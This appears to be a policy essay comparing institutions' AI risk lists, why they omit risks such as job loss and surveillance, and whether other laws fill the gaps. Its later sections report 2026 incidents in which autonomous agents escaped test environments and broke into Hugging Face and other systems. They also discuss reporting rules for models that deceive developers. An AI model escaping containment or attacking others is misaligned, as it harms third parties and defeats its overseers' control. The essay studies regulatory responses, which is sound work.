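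*Unmitigated?*, a study of large companies, gives this narrower version only limited support. The companies that experts judged most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. If companies mainly hid their own part in a risk, the most responsible ones should have been noticeably less likely to mention it. Hardly any of the companies mentioned concentration of power, though many of the world's largest companies don't develop AI and would lose little by naming that risk. Indifference may explain these omissions better than concealment, especially since 32% of the largest 100 companies acknowledged no AI risks.

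Political instruction is almost impossible to prove unless the government publishes the order, as the White House did with NIST. If Chinese officials told TC260's drafters to leave out state surveillance, outsiders are unlikely to find out. The drafters may also have known to avoid the subject without being told.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) borrows the idea of "sociotechnical imaginaries" to argue that shared pictures of the future work somewhat like doctrine, shaping what governments study, fund and regulate. A government that pictures AI mainly as an economic race will tend to see a slow rollout as the danger. But officials can also choose a picture that suits a decision they have already made, so finding a belief and a policy together doesn't show which came first.

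Inviting people to participate doesn't ensure that their concerns reach the text, though participation seems the easiest cause to fix. Before NIST published its 2023 framework, it issued a formal request for information, held three workshops and invited comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework still contained no advice on job loss. A list of participants can't show whether nobody pressed the subject hard enough or NIST heard the concern and decided that it belonged elsewhere.

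### Five revisions as tests

We can learn more about why an institution omits certain risks from revisions to its own list than from comparing, say, China with the Vatican, which differ in almost everything, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. When an institution changes its list within a year or two, its powers, interests and beliefs have usually changed very little, so they are unlikely to be the whole reason for the change.

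| Revision | Change | Supports | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vatican, 2025 to 2026 | Human survival left out, exploited labour added | Participation | Doctrine |
| China, 2024 to 2025 | Emotional dependence added, job loss expanded | Events between editions | Doctrine and mandate |
| EU Code, November 2024 to March 2025 | Discrimination and automated AI research lost their separate places | Drafters' judgement | Mandate alone |
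| NIST, from July 2025 | White House ordered three subjects removed | Political instruction | None yet |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2026 | Persuasion dropped, manipulation later covered elsewhere | Mandate | Tools |

Catholic doctrine probably doesn't explain why *Magnifica Humanitas* leaves out superintelligence, because the Vatican's 2025 note rested on the same teaching about the human person and still discussed threats to human survival. The author changed between the two documents. Pope Leo had the anniversary of a letter about industrial workers in mind, and may well have given more attention to labour and less to AGI without changing any belief.

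China's list of risks grew between 2024 and 2025, more likely because chatbots had become more capable and more widely used than because of official doctrine. The committee, the regulator and the ruling party were the same in both years. Marxism may have shaped the second edition's explanation of job loss, but it was just as official in 2024, so it can't account for the timing. The choice of drafters doesn't explain much either, since different bodies helped to draft the 2025 and 2026 editions and the list kept growing in the same direction.

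Self-interest is better at explaining what stayed the same, the apparent silence on state surveillance. But TC260 also criticised the open models that Chinese companies release, so the explanation works only if the interest is in the state's power, not in the success of Chinese industry.

The EU's Code of Practice included discrimination in an earlier draft and later dropped it, although the AI Act did not change in between. The Act's definition of systemic risk gave the drafters a respectable reason to drop it, but the same reason had applied when they included it. A mandate of this kind sets limits but leaves drafters a lot of room within them. The wording on wider risks became stronger after protests, which suggests that participation can change a text in small ways. The Commission may have wanted a shorter list so that more companies would sign, but the public arguments over the drafts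 don't establish this.

NIST is the clearest example of political instruction, although it hasn't yet published a revised text. The instruction also added work. In March, NIST (2026) presented a list of tasks from the AI Action Plan that includes testing Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The White House therefore wants NIST to look for the filtering that China's standard requires. The list also includes considering a formal guideline on evaluating deepfakes, so the administration evidently objects to only some work on false content.

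Instructions can also change words without changing much else. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but left existing legal definitions alone, according to *AI by any other name?* (Dickey). In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still using the old term. A change in who takes part may last longer. NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, changed the group's scope and called for new members, according to FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name*.

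The instruction can't explain NIST's older omissions, such as job loss, because NIST published both of its main documents under President Biden, whose order on AI covered the displacement of workers.

OpenAI's case is the best evidence that legal mandates help explain which risks an institution leaves out. After removing persuasion, the company returned to manipulation only when it had to address the EU's criteria. A lack of tools doesn't explain the gap, because OpenAI had already defined levels of persuasive ability in 2023. Self-interest explains the removal less well than it seems to. A company that wanted fewer obstacles to releasing models would have had more reason to drop cybersecurity, which later required expensive safeguards. Google, which has similar commercial interests, added a threshold for manipulation in the same year that OpenAI removed persuasion.

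### Institutions outside the five

If these explanations are right, they should also work for institutions that weren't used to develop them. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is an easy case. Its framework for bank examiners (OCC 2026) has sections on model risk, outside vendors, privacy, cybersecurity, compliance and keeping services running, all of which examiners already check. No section heading concerns job loss, energy use or weapons, even though banks employ many people whose work AI could do. Both explanations, mandate and tools, predict this list almost perfectly.

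*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examines 35 speeches and other public statements by African governments from 2023 to 2026, along with the strategies of the African Union and twelve countries. All the governments present AI mainly as a means of development. They discuss safety unevenly and mostly in terms of near-term harms. According to the study, long-term structural risks, such as concentrated power and dependence on infrastructure designed elsewhere, are less visible in policy debate.

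This is surprising if institutions name the dangers that threaten them most. African countries import most of their advanced AI, and China and the Vatican have both warned about dependence on foreign technology. Governments hoping for foreign investment may not want to describe the investors as a threat. A government without enough electricity or computing power may also see too little AI as the greater danger. Doctrine, in the broad sense of a shared picture of the future, is probably the best explanation, but the evidence doesn't rule out the other two.

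The same study also counts against the tools explanation. It finds that where African strategies do address safety, they probably go beyond what the institutions can carry out. Governments can evidently list a risk they have no way to manage, perhaps because they have seen it in other countries' documents.

American state legislatures have wide powers and can hear from anyone they like. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by their AI committees with research on how people interact with computers. Familiar problems came up at similar rates in both. Misinformation appeared in 46% of the relevant research papers and 44% of the reports, and excessive reliance on AI in 32% and 27%. But 48% of the papers discussed AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human values, and none of the reports did.

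Who participates may explain that zero better than mandate or a lack of tools does. Legislators hear from constituents who have seen a fake video or received a wrong answer from a chatbot, but very few constituents have encountered a model that resisted its instructions. This is a guess, because the comparison doesn't include a record of who testified. Mandate doesn't explain the zero, since California has passed a law on the most capable models. Lack of tools doesn't explain it well either, because a committee report only has to describe a problem.

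### Date, genre, copying and honest disagreement

Timing alone can explain some gaps. NIST's 2024 document and Leo's encyclical both came out before the first break-ins by AI agents became public. In October 2026, after those break-ins, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test agents (gHale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*). TC260 described similar behaviour in its September edition. Because such different institutions turned to the same danger within weeks of each other, the break-ins are a better explanation than anything particular to one institution.

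But a document's date doesn't always show what prompted it. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a federal directive prompted NIST's report on AI incidents, which describes a workshop held on 14 May. The directive was the AI Action Plan, which also ordered NIST to remove three subjects. The report looks like a response to the summer's events only because it came out in November 2026 and covers unintended actions by AI. Timing also can't explain why a document omits job loss or concentrated power, which people were worrying about long before any of these texts existed.

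Genre explains many of the omissions. Readers don't expect a bank examiner's manual to discuss the soul or an encyclical to set an error rate. Length explains less than one might expect, as the Vatican's short 2025 note shows.

Copying mostly explains why lists agree, as with the EU's Code and OpenAI's 2026 document, but it can also spread omissions. If several companies take their list from the Code, a risk its drafters left out may be missing from all their policies, and their agreement will look like a considered judgement that the risk is minor.

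People also sincerely disagree about which dangers are real or urgent. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers, half from AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that have already occurred, and the safety papers dealt more with dangers that more capable models might bring. A language model classified 95.4% of the papers as not engaging with the other field. Only 59 papers seriously attempted to connect the two.

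The 95.4% figure exaggerates the hostility between the fields, because most research papers are narrow. Someone measuring errors in facial recognition has little reason to discuss biological weapons. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational, and both fields were concerned about transparency and weak governance. Still, the division could easily carry over into official documents. An agency that hires mainly from one field will get that field's list of risks, even if nobody was told to omit anything or had anything to hide. This is also a problem of who participates, but the remedy is less obvious because the people writing the list sincerely believe they have included what matters.

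### Explanations that fit any list

With six explanations and several rivals to choose from, we can explain any gap after finding it. Stelling and colleagues found that Nvidia's safety framework covers persuasion and large-scale discrimination but not loss of control or automated AI research. A critic could say that a company selling chips doesn't want to discourage research that uses so many of them. If Nvidia had done the opposite, the critic could have said that a chipmaker is happy to warn about dangers that other companies would be blamed for. Both explanations sound reasonable, so we would need further evidence to accept either.

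Some tests are also too easy. Mandate, self-interest and participation all predict that a trade union will worry about jobs and an insurer about claims it can't price, so confirming this wouldn't show which of the three was responsible. A union that ignored job loss would be much more informative. For the same reason, the African strategies are more useful here than the bank regulator's framework, even though the bank regulator fits the theory better.

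It is a good safeguard to decide in advance what would count against an explanation, and we can do this for NIST because its revision is unfinished. If political instruction explains NIST's omissions, the revision should drop misinformation, diversity and climate change and give job loss no more attention than before. If NIST keeps most of the advice under different names, the order will have changed its vocabulary more than its list of risks. If NIST adds tests for models that resist being shut down without being ordered to, the events of 2026 will be a better explanation than political instruction. For China, an entry on officials' misuse of surveillance in the next edition would be strong evidence against self-interest as the explanation.

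## Does a gap in a document leave people unprotected?

A risk that one document leaves out may be covered by another. A building code doesn't mention drunk driving, which traffic law covers. Similarly, the AI Act covers products and models, data protection law covers personal information, and labour law covers dismissals. A list of what each document leaves out may therefore show little more than how institutions have divided the work.

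The most serious objection to this comparison is that other instruments may cover what a document leaves out. The objection holds for many of the zeros in the table of grades, but each gap has to be checked separately. Another instrument fills a gap if it protects the same people from the same harm and gives somebody the power to act.

### Gaps that other rules fill

The objection is strongest for privacy in the EU. The GDPR limits the personal data that companies can use to train models. Platforms that use AI to moderate content or place advertisements must comply with the Digital Services Act as well as the AI Act. Kyrychenko and colleagues even think the rules overlap too much, since one decision by an AI system can break several laws and bring a penalty under each.

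Data protection law also protects people from some harms that have little to do with data. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly because the company had no effective way to keep children off the service. But the law protects people from emotional dependence only incidentally, because a company that checks ages and handles data lawfully can still sell a lonely adult a chatbot that keeps him talking all night.

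Job loss is partly covered too. Under EU law, an employer planning mass dismissals must first consult workers' representatives and notify the authorities, whether the cause is software or a recession. The employer can still go ahead with the dismissals. These rules don't cover a freelance translator who loses her clients to a chatbot, because no employer has dismissed her.

Several gaps in China's standards also look smaller alongside its regulations. Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the files. The 2026 measures on humanlike services give dependent users legal protection, which TC260's advice can't. China's personal information law applies to government bodies as well as companies, so citizens have some rights on paper even though TC260's framework appears not to cover state surveillance. However, an agency can handle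 people's data without telling them if notice would hinder its work, and the authorities that enforce the law are part of the same state.

American law often protects people by sector rather than by technology. A lender that refuses someone credit must be able to give the main reasons, even if software made the decision. Large employers must usually give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. NIST says almost nothing about job loss. That gap matters less because workers have some protection elsewhere, but 60 days is not long for someone whose occupation is disappearing.

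Companies' usage policies cover some harms that their frontier safety policies leave out, such as harassment. But a usage policy is an agreement between a company and its customer. A woman whose former partner uses a chatbot to harass her can report him, but she generally can't make the company enforce its policy. Usage policies are also hard to enforce once anyone can download the model.

### What 684 federal documents leave thin

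Hung and colleagues compared American policy with expert opinion more systematically. In their 684 federal documents, dated January 2020 to January 2026, they measured how often documents on each of the 24 MIT risks mention each of 14 sectors, such as finance and health care. They then compared the results with ratings by 272 experts of each sector's vulnerability to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds in late 2025, which keeps the best-known people from dominating.

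For each sector and risk, the basic calculation is:

gap = (expert rating − 1) / 4 − share of the documents on that risk that mention the sector

For example, the experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and scams, but only 20% of the documents on that risk mention finance. With a rating of 5, the gap is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. A second version of the score also counts how much detail the documents give, so that passing mentions alone don't give a sector a good score. The researchers combine each sector's 24 gaps, giving extra weight to large ones.

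| Sector | Documents that mention it | Experts' view |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | Highly vulnerable to most kinds of risk |
| Public administration | 392 | Median rating above 4 for only three risks |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | Highly vulnerable |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | Median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks |

Finance and health care have the largest gaps when detail is taken into account. The government seems to have written most about AI in its own offices, probably because it can give orders to its own staff without passing a law.

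Coverage is also shallow. For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it describe clear measures against it. Security weaknesses in AI systems appear in 332 documents, but only 73 of these cover them well. Only one of the 21 documents that mention the concentration of power covers it well, and no document mentions AI welfare.

These figures can't show that bank customers or patients are unprotected, because the archive behind the study mostly excludes general laws. Finance and health care are among the most heavily regulated sectors in the country, so the largest gaps are where the excluded laws are likely to matter most. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that general rules may not fully address problems such as manipulation by algorithms or decisions that nobody can explain.

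The scores have other weaknesses. A sector rated 5 has a gap unless it appears in every document on a risk. That standard would be absurd, so the researchers treat the scores only as a ranking. They count a narrow bill and a major executive order equally, leave out state law and rely on a language model's classifications. No document mentions AI welfare, so the experts' full rating of a bank's vulnerability to it counts as a gap. The researchers also give results without that risk.

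The study is more informative about harms that don't fit an existing legal category. Hung and colleagues find that gaps tend to occur where harm is indirect or builds up slowly, or where nobody is clearly responsible. Older laws are less likely to help in these cases because legislators usually write laws about harms they can attribute to someone. Examples include the concentration of power and failures among interacting agents.

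Only 38 of the documents mention AI that pursues goals that conflict with human goals, and ten cover it well. The latest of them dates from January 2026, six months before this danger became much less theoretical.

### The agent incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, OpenAI revealed five days later that the agents responsible were built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. The agents had escaped the test environment during an internal test of their cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and entered the systems of three organisations. Other developers confirmed similar intrusions, and around the start of September another incident involving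 OpenAI's models affected a German website.

These events test the five kinds of document well because the models caused the damage before release, or at least outside ordinary commercial use. A framework could have helped only if it named the danger and applied at that stage.

| Framework | Named the danger before July 2026? | Applied to testing before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, as loss of control and cyber offence | Disputed |
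| Chinese standards and guidance | Yes, as loss of control | Only as advice to developers |
| NIST | No, though it advised on switching systems off | Only as general advice |
| Religious documents | Briefly, in the Vatican's 2025 note | No |
| Company policies | Yes, as misalignment | Yes, in part |

The companies' own policies did best on both questions, yet the models that broke out belonged to these companies. OpenAI's policy had covered misaligned models in internal use for more than a year. Its gap was in the safeguards, and a comparison of risk lists would not have revealed it.

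Other rules did little to prevent the break-ins. Hacking is a crime, but criminal law generally requires a person who intended it, and nobody appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A victim can sue for damages, but only after the harm is done. Usage policies did not apply because no customer was involved.

The law can also help by making companies report incidents, so that regulators and other developers can prepare. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office. But Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch show in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* how easily the duty to report might not have applied.

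Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in seems to fit none of these, since "property" appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding. OpenAI didn't report an earlier incident, in May 2026, in which its agents interfered with a public software registry. *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that the EU's draft guidance on incidents assumes a single system failing once. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

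California's SB 53 often wouldn't require developers to report such an event either. LawAI explains that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require physical harm or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent could therefore escape a test and attack another company without its developer having to tell the state. The governor has since ordered officials to recommend changes, including a new definition that covers such break-ins.

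### Does the EU's research exemption apply?

The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Whether this exemption covers the break-ins is still unsettled.

The companies' best argument is the exemption's wording, which describes what a developer does when it tests an unreleased model in a closed environment. The law firm Weil similarly advises in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that the Act generally doesn't apply to a model used only inside a company, as long as the model isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. An AI company could fail the first condition, because an internal model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot may well be essential to it.

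The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover models they keep in-house. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says the law can't create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts acting in the real world.

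The exception for real-world testing is a weak basis for Uuk's point. The Act describes such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to collect reliable data, which suggests something a company plans, whereas an escape is an accident. Article 55 is a better basis for it, because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. This would make poor containment during development a breach in itself, at least for a model that later goes on sale.

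In OpenAI's incident, the unreleased model did most of the damage, but agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the whole incident within the reporting duty, including the other model's part. The Commission would find the exemption much harder to overcome if every agent had used an internal model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

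The Commission has moved fairly quickly. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them. On 9 October, the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies separate requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

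On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that the Commission doesn't regard the exemption as a complete defence.

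Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in June that the Act already covered AI agents, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that she still considered the rules adequate in October, after the break-ins. But Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach doesn't give enough legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad. He is probably right that the Commission should publish its interpretation, since a company can't follow one it first learns about during an investigation.

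Even a clear interpretation may not deter the largest companies. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual turnover. It can also ask the provider to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing, so the lawyer Barry Scannell slightly understated its powers when he told MLex that the AI Office can ultimately do no more than impose fines. But withdrawal has no effect if the company never offered the model for sale.

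### The drawbacks of longer lists

Adding an entry for every gap could make the documents less useful. Earlier in 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If they had to check four risks at 30 companies, each person would have three checks to make, compared with more than thirteen for eighteen risks. The office doesn't divide its work so evenly, but a longer list would still leave less time for each risk unless it hired more people.

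Adding a risk to a document can also create a false impression of safety. Hung and colleagues raise the possibility of "symbolic governance", in which a document acknowledges a risk but doesn't turn it into anything that someone can apply or enforce. They caution that a short passage doesn't prove this, because legislators may have kept it short to stay flexible. Loss of control is a clearer example of the danger, because the EU, China and the leading companies all listed it by July 2026, but this didn't make Hugging Face any safer.

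Listing a risk in a voluntary document can still help regulators interpret a binding law later, though this does little for the first victims. Bastians and Herbosch rely partly on the Code's entry on cyber offence when they argue that companies must report attacks by their models. Without that entry, the Commission would have a weaker case.

A framework can close some gaps without adding a risk to its list. LawAI wants California to require a report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no one is hurt. A company can observe both events, so it wouldn't have to decide whether an incident had made a catastrophe more likely. LawAI would also apply the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general models, including those still in training.

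Other gaps have no existing duty that could be extended to cover them. The AI Office now has an online tool through which anyone can report a breach of the Act by the providers it supervises, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Someone who finds that an AI system is manipulating people can use it, but a data labeller can't use it to complain about her working conditions, because the Act has no rule on them.
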